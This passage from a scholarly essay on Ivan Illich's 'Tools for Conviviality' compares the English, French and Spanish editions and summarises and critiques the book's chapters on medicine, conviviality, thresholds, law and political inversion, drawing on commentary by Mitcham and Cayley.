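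Another change may have introduced a mistake. In the English version, one of the main speakers at the American Medical Association's 1970 convention urges "her pediatric colleagues" to treat every newborn as a patient until someone certifies the child as healthy. In the French version, the speaker is the association's president, and Illich adds that nobody objected. The two versions cannot both be right, because the association had no woman president until 1998. Illich does not name the speaker in either version.

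Most of the reworking makes the argument sharper. Illich adds that 27 percent of American medical spending goes to old people, who are 9 percent of the population, and that Nixon and Brezhnev chose the diseases of the ageing rich as their first field of scientific cooperation. He cuts an English passage that credits medicine with a treatment for syphilis and insulin for diabetes, and gives more space to sewers, chlorinated water and flytraps. He had asserted in English that many shamans and herb doctors always had equal or better results than medical graduates, but in French he writes only that they claimed similar results, in a world with a different idea of health, which is easier to defend.

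The introduction also changed in tone. The "essay" that Illich had submitted for comment became a "manifesto", and research that "we" had conducted at CIDOC became research that "I" have been pursuing. The preface still thanks the seminar participants, but the main text reads more like the work of one man. Illich also sharpened his warning about thresholds, writing that past a certain point the tool turns from servant into despot and "the great confinement" begins. The phrase is close to Michel Foucault's for the locking up of the poor and the mad in the seventeenth century.

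In French, Illich replaced the "politically interrelated individuals" of the English definition of "convivial" with the person integrated into the community, and the managers with a body of specialists. His best-known addition was a short sentence: "Conviviale est la société où l'homme contrôle l'outil" (a convivial society is one where man controls the tool). *Le Monde* used it as a headline on December 5, 2002, three days after Illich died. The sentence is easier to remember than the English definition but less exact, because it omits the word "politically" and because a motorist also controls his car in the ordinary sense.

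### The Spanish version

The title page of the Barcelona edition lists *Tools for Conviviality* as the original, but in the preface Illich thanks Matea Padilla de Gossmann for a Spanish version "del francés" (from the French). The Spanish text confirms that it was translated from the French.

| Passage | English, 1973 | French, 1973 | Spanish, 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peasants whom Shanghai's doctors ignored | 5 million | 500 million | 500 million |
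| Sentence on man controlling the tool | Absent | Present | Present |
| Speaker at the 1970 medical convention | A woman, one of the main speakers | The president | The president |
| Nixon and Brezhnev on diseases of the ageing rich | Absent | Present | Present |
| Mass education by new means | Technically more feasible than schools | Raises hardly any technical problems | Does nothing to solve technical problems |

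The last row is the best evidence, because the Spanish translator misread the French statement that conditioning the masses through lifelong education hardly raises any technical problems. Nobody working from the English could have made this mistake. A similar error reverses the meaning of another sentence. In French, industrial production makes people the raw material that the tool works on, while in Spanish they are the raw material that makes the tool. The English edition has no such sentence. Anyone who quotes the Spanish book against the English one may therefore be quoting a translator's mistake.

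*Illich rebelde* traces *La convivencialidad* to the CIDOC *Cuadernos*. That may be true of an earlier Spanish text, but the book Barral published was translated back into Spanish by way of English and French.

The Spanish text also contains passages found in neither the English nor the French. In those versions, Illich had written that a society must set pedagogical limits on industrial growth. In the Spanish, the limits are on the "pedagogical and therapeutic manipulation" that growth may demand, which brings medicine into a conclusion that had been about schools. According to another new sentence, "dimensional analysis", a term from physics, will give the relation between people and their tools an absolute, "natural" meaning. A translator might have added the note explaining that help at a deathbed means the company of family or friends, but the claim about dimensional analysis is more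 likely to be Illich's own. It is an ambitious claim, because he gives no units for measuring that relation.

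## The argument of the five chapters, from Two Watersheds to Political Inversion

The first edition has five chapters in 110 pages. Illich begins with the history of one profession and ends with the collapse of industrial society. Most of the argument in between depends on the idea of a threshold, which he introduces on the first page.

### Two Watersheds

Medicine is the only example Illich develops at length. It passed its first watershed around 1913, when a patient with a standard disease began to have a better than even chance of effective treatment from a medical graduate. Many of the most useful discoveries were cheap and simple, such as clean water, rat control, quinine for malaria, and insulin that diabetics could inject themselves, but doctors demanded longer training for anyone who wanted to apply them. Illich also holds that death rates fell mostly because of better sanitation,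 farming and habits, and only occasionally because of doctors.

He puts the second watershed in the mid-1950s. By then doctors had bred drug-resistant microbes, and the cost of prolonging sick lives far exceeded the cost of healing. Mothers, aunts and neighbours no longer cared for the sick and dying, so demand for professionals grew faster than the profession could meet it. Illich defines the watershed in economic terms: medicine approaches it when further professionalisation adds less and less to most people's physical well-being, and passes it when further growth adds to their suffering.

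Illich writes on the same page that society has no quantitative standard for adding up illusion, loneliness, prolonged suffering and the other harms, which leaves no way to test this definition. Doctors in 1913 could count recoveries, but nobody in 1955 could have calculated whether medicine did more harm than good. Illich adds that readers need not accept either date. He supports his claim about medicine's overall effect with examples but no totals.

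Illich extends the pattern to education, social work, transport, civil engineering and the mail in a single paragraph. The mail is an odd choice, because fifteen pages later he presents it as a convivial institution.

Illich also uses China as an example of a society that inverted an institution. Laymen took short courses that began with dissecting pigs, then went back to their ordinary jobs and treated fellow workers when necessary. China planned to have one of these "barefoot doctors" for every hundred people. Illich's evidence is a Shanghai medical college's account of itself during the Cultural Revolution. He concludes that sudden inversion is possible, but he doubts that the barefoot doctors could resist a profession that wanted them as its lowest grade. His doubt was well founded, since in 1985 the Chinese health ministry dropped the title and required an examination for those who wanted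 to become "village doctors".

Elsewhere, Illich argues, governments of the 1960s responded to failure with more of whatever had failed, whether bombs, police, medical examinations or teachers. He offers an alternative in the next chapter.

### Convivial Reconstruction

Illich traces this escalation to a failed experiment. For a century, industrial societies tried to replace slaves with machines and to school people to serve the machines. He argues that machines used this way enslave people, and that people need tools to work with rather than tools that work for them.

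He supports this with an argument about energy. A person can burn 2,500 calories a day, and four-fifths of them go to keeping the body alive. Much of the rest goes on chores that no master can take over. A preindustrial ruler could therefore draw only a small surplus from each subject and gain more power only by controlling more people. Engines removed this limit. A jet pilot supplies almost none of the plane's power and follows data that a computer has processed. Mitcham thinks Illich went further here than earlier critics such as Lewis Mumford and Marshall McLuhan, because he explained the effects of tools by their inner structure, meaning where their energy and guidance come from.

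Illich names survival, justice and self-defined work as the values that should limit tools, and argues that none of them guarantees the next. People can survive in prison, so survival does not ensure justice. A society could distribute industrial products fairly and still leave everyone equally enslaved to the tools that make them. He therefore extends justice to what people put into production, especially the energy they control. He argues that society should restrict a person's liberty only to protect the equal liberty of others, and should exclude tools that by their nature violate this rule.

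Mitcham compares the rule with John Stuart Mill's principle of liberty and doubts that a principle about interfering with other people can govern the design of tools. He also objects that banning some constructions leaves open what to build instead. The second objection is weak because Illich asks only for "negative design criteria", which exclude some tools without prescribing others.

In this chapter Illich makes a firmer claim of the hypothesis about ownership he had put to the Latin Americans, arguing that nobody can really own a tool that nobody can control. A network of multilane highways, a strip mine or a compulsory school system is destructive whether it belongs to the Mafia, stockholders, the state or a workers' commune. As long as people condemn Ford only for making Ford rich, they will believe that the same factory could make the public rich. Illich blames Stalin, who in 1931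 interpreted control over the means of production as raising output by controlling the producer. Socialists and capitalists have since measured development in the same way.

Illich still wants public ownership, but he also wants the public to decide the structure of tools. He goes too far in treating ownership as secondary. A commune that lived beside its own strip mine might dig more slowly than distant stockholders would, so ownership can affect how much damage a destructive tool does.

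Illich does not reject large or advanced tools altogether. He accepts the telephone, his standard example of a convivial institution, as well as trains, ocean-going ships and even television. He also accepts some fast intercity transport, provided that its layout does not impose the same speeds on every other route. He cares about the balance between tools that create the demands they satisfy and tools that help people pursue their own aims, and he expects that balance to vary between societies.

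Mitcham argues that Illich's analysis of energy implies that traditional tools are more convivial than modern machines, although Illich states that conviviality does not depend on how advanced a tool is. The telephone counts as convivial because anyone can use it for any purpose, however it is powered. Illich therefore has separate tests for access and energy, and he does not explain what to do when they conflict. Mitcham also objects to calling both hammers and school systems "tools", since the number of people involved and the bureaucracy matter more in an institution than energy does.

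The chapter's best evidence comes from housing and transport. In 1945, owners built, or took full responsibility for building, 32 percent of the one-family homes in Massachusetts. By 1970 the share had fallen to 11 percent, although materials for self-building had improved. Illich blames unions, building codes, mortgage rules and markets. Rising incomes may explain part of the fall, since some families presumably preferred to buy.

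In Mexico in the 1930s, tough trucks on dirt roads let villagers ride to market with their pigs at well under 20 miles an hour. After 1945 the government built highways between the main centres. In two large states, fewer than one person in a hundred travelled more than 15 miles in any one hour during 1970. Very few people therefore gained from fast roads, but it does not follow that everyone else lost time.

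At the end of the chapter, Illich admits that an attractive alternative will not persuade people who have staked their security on growth, so he has to show that their present tools threaten survival.

### The Multiple Balance

Illich describes human life as an equilibrium that can shift within limits, and industry as a system organised for unlimited expansion. An overgrown tool can upset the equilibrium in six ways.

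| Heading | What has to stay in balance | How the balance fails |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Degradation | Human activity and the natural environment | Population, consumption and faulty technology exhaust or poison the environment |
| Radical Monopoly | What people do for themselves and what they get ready-made | One kind of product shuts out other ways of meeting a need |
| Overprogramming | What people learn from living and what others teach them | Complex tools and specialised work require more and more instruction |
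| Polarization | The power of the few and the power of the many | Large machines put more energy under the control of fewer people |
| Obsolescence | Change and tradition | Compulsory new models devalue what people have, and precedents lose their use |
| Frustration | What a tool costs its users and what it gives them | The tool takes more time or effort than it saves |

Two American biologists, Paul Ehrlich and Barry Commoner, were then arguing over whether population or technology did more harm to the environment. Illich thinks both causes arise from the other imbalances. For example, he attributes overpopulation to a distorted balance of learning, because people who depend on teachers do not learn to set limits for themselves. He fears that a government that looked only at the environment would end up managing births and consumption centrally. He himself wants effective birth control everywhere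 within ten years, but he wants it to be voluntary. He regards contraceptives as model convivial tools because any reasonably careful person can use them.

Illich explains radical monopoly by contrasting it with the ordinary kind. If Coca-Cola were the only soft drink in a country, thirsty people could still drink water. Cars have a radical monopoly in Los Angeles because they have made it almost impossible to get around on foot. He uses funerals in Mexico to show how such a monopoly begins. A generation earlier, families did everything except open the grave and bless the body. In the 1960s funeral homes gained control of new cemeteries and sold complete packages, and by the time he wrote, legislators were making the undertaker compulsory.

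Illich thought that consumer protection and state planning both strengthen radical monopolies. In a market economy, a man who treats his flu by staying in bed loses only his wages, but where a government provides free medicine and sets national production targets, his neighbours can accuse him of sabotage.

On polarization, Illich estimates that machines supply fifteen times as much power as human muscle in China and three hundred times as much in the United States. Progressive taxes can even out private consumption, but they do not change who controls the machines. He therefore has little hope for movements that seek a fair share of the best jobs for women or black Americans. He thinks women could stop industrial growth if they demanded equal work for everyone instead of equal pay. They would have to give up a gain they could win soon for one that depends on everybody else, and he does not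 say why they should.

Frustration differs from the other five because it can begin before a tool endangers anyone's survival. Here Illich returns to the second watershed, where an institution starts to defeat its own purpose. He reuses his example from the New York talk, in which faster vehicles leave people with less time, and now puts the turning point at roughly the speed of a bicycle.

### The evidence for the thresholds

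Transport is the strictest test of the central claim, because researchers can measure speed and time. Illich expects the critical speed to vary with geography, culture and technology, but says it always falls within a narrow range near cycling speed. He gives no travel times or calculation, and he does not publish the comparison of several countries that he mentioned in his New York talk.

Some of his incidental figures are also imprecise. He writes that Phileas Fogg, travelling at a constant 20 miles an hour, could have gone round the world in forty days, but Fogg's route in Jules Verne's novel is 26,000 miles, which would take 54 days at that speed. He gives the number of schoolmates the girl treated as 119 in the talk and "some 130" in the book.

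Illich answers that the book is a progress report and that the theory has still to be written. He assigns the missing work to "counterfoil research", in which researchers would detect the early stages of harm from a tool and devise better tools. They would also look for natural scales of distance, time, population and energy for each social unit, from the small group to the state. The plan is reasonable, but he also asserts that several major institutions crossed their second watershed within a single decade, which he could know only if the research had already been done.

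In *Illich as Revolutionary*, Cayley defends the lack of a fixed point. He argues that people can disagree about the right speed limit or a tolerable degree of inequality, as long as they accept balance as the aim. He places Illich beside the Austrian thinker Leopold Kohr, who traced social misery to excessive size, and biologists who found that an animal's form works only at a certain scale. Cayley's defence works for limits that a community chooses for itself, but Illich separates these from the outer barriers beyond which no society can survive. Illich says those barriers are common to all postindustrial societies, so they cannot depend on local judgment and need evidence.

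Illich made the idea clearer in his later work. Mitcham (2023) recounts in *Postscript* that Illich used the term "counterproductivity" in *Medical Nemesis* (1976) and distinguished it from declining marginal utility and from costs that fall on outsiders. The 1973 chapter on medicine does not separate these ideas. Illich defines the watershed there by marginal utility, and his examples include resistant microbes, which can infect people who have never seen a doctor. Mitcham also quotes a 1993 tribute in which Illich says that the French social theorist Jacques Ellul's concept of "technique" had enabled him to identify the thresholds. The idea thus came partly from philosophy, which may help explain why the measurements are missing.

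### Recovery

To set their own limits, communities must be able to discuss them. Illich names three obstacles, and the first is faith in science. People believe that science, as an institution, produces better knowledge than their own, so they stop trusting their judgment. Experts would set limits just below the level at which the public complains too loudly. Experts can measure what a body endures, as Nazi doctors did, but only people themselves can decide what they will tolerate. Illich still expects scientists to warn people when an activity threatens one of the balances.

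The corruption of language is the second obstacle. "I want to learn" becomes "I want to get an education", and a wish to walk becomes a need for transportation. The change from verb to noun presents something the speaker does as something that somebody else must supply. Political disputes then become contests for shares of a scarce commodity, and people cannot easily argue for the freedom to act without it. The examples are telling, but Illich offers no evidence that the change in grammar causes the change in politics rather than reflects it.

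The third obstacle is a loss of confidence in law. Illich admits that courts and legislatures have mostly served industrial growth, but he distinguishes the content of laws from the procedure that produces them. He thinks two features of the common law make it usable against overgrowth. The first is continuity. Because judges decide like cases alike and adapt past experience to present disputes, they could develop limits on industry case by case without overthrowing the legal order. The second is its adversary form, in which a court hears each party state its own interest instead of starting from an official view of what is good, and the law treats a citizen and a corporation as equals. He adds that most constitutions would allow a legislature to cap productivity, privilege or professional monopoly.

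Illich considers the objections that lawyers and judges share the general belief in growth, that existing laws embody it, and that more litigation would make justice slower and scarcer. He replies that people can use the same legal procedure for the opposite purpose, and that he wants citizens to oppose corporations in court, not one another. He adds that even a lawyer who loses can use the drama of the courtroom to make a point.

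Two of Illich's arguments weaken his case for relying on the law. He says that a kind teacher cannot make a compulsory school convivial, because its structure is wrong, yet he believes that the structure of the law is still sound after generations of misuse. To defend this, he would have to show that high costs and a closed profession are not part of that structure, but he only asserts it. He also argues under "Obsolescence" that rapid change makes precedents useless, so the common law should be weakest in the rapidly changing society he wants it to restrain.

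The more modest claim that citizens can use the courts to block particular projects is easier to defend. Mitcham credits Illich with recommending legal action before it became common among environmental and antinuclear campaigners. Conservationists had already used it with some success in 1965, when an American court let them challenge a planned power plant at Storm King Mountain in New York.

### Political Inversion

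A lawsuit can stop a project, but limits for a whole society need majority support. Illich calls the alternative "managerial fascism", in which officials set every limit just short of disaster and re-engineer people to put up with the result. He explains under four headings how a majority might form.

In "Myths and Majorities" Illich denies that an unbeatable majority for growth exists. An ecologist who flies to a conference, an economist who tries to create jobs and a slum-dweller in Detroit who buys a colour television on credit all contribute to growth, but they have different interests. They cannot be a majority against limits, because limits have never been an issue. Nor can anyone assemble a majority for limits until they become one.

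"From Breakdown to Chaos" describes how the issue would arise. Several institutions fail together, and some unforeseen event has the effect that the Wall Street crash had in 1929. Almost overnight, people lose confidence in industry, as many once did in the Roman Church. Illich compares this to the eddies below a waterfall, which keep their pattern for many seasons until one more stone rearranges them all. Disaster also weakens those in power and forces them to look for allies, so groups that had been shut out can gain influence, as when American industry needed black workers during the Second World War.

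Such a crash could just as easily lead to dictatorship. In "Insight into Crisis" Illich argues that the crash will give people a real choice only if some groups already understand the failure, can explain it in ordinary language, and can propose a procedure that others respect. This is why he had to deal with language and law first.

In "Sudden Change", Illich warns these groups against becoming a party or an anti-growth elite, because either would take over the industrial system and manage it. People with very different views can form a majority for a single limit. Childless taxpayers, parents who prefer church schools and opponents of compulsory education might all vote to cut school budgets. In normal times their vote would only make a smaller school system more secure, but in a general crisis it could begin an inversion. Poor countries could adopt limits at once and skip the industrial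 age.

Lapierre had asked which political forces would take up the programme, and the mixed coalition is a better answer than the one in the *Esprit* text. Illich's forecast is much weaker. He says he can only conjecture how the breakdown will come, but he is sure that growth will stop and expects the decisive event very soon. The oil embargo of October 1973, six months after publication, was close to the kind of trigger he had in mind. The United States even lowered its speed limit to 55 miles an hour, but did so to save fuel, and the public did not turn against industry.

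### Mitcham and Cayley on the book as a whole

Mitcham treats the two long chapters, of 36 and 38 pages by his count, as complementary centres of the book. In his reading, "Convivial Reconstruction" is the carrot, a picture of what people could have, and "The Multiple Balance" is the stick, the danger that will force them to choose it. He finds the same alternation on a smaller scale in "Recovery" and "Political Inversion". This agrees with Illich's remark, at the end of the second chapter, that attraction would not be enough. The division is not strict, since "Convivial Reconstruction" also describes the damage done by Mexican highways and building codes, and "The Multiple Balance" includes Illich's praise of libraries and contraceptives.

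Cayley organises his reading around the word "inversion", which he takes to be a practical restatement of religious conversion. Mitcham also connects the two words, and both writers stress that Illich denied that tools are neutral. They differ over the threat Illich describes, which Mitcham treats as part of the argument's structure. Cayley considers the book the nearest Illich came to a political programme, but he finds a "dark undertow" in it, with warnings so vivid that they sometimes overshadow the hope.

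Cayley's view has some support from Illich's life. Illich told him years later that he had broken down when he began writing the book in 1971, in what was probably the only deep depression of his life, and that he might have stopped writing if he had had a son. He seems to have believed the warnings himself, rather than including them only to persuade readers.
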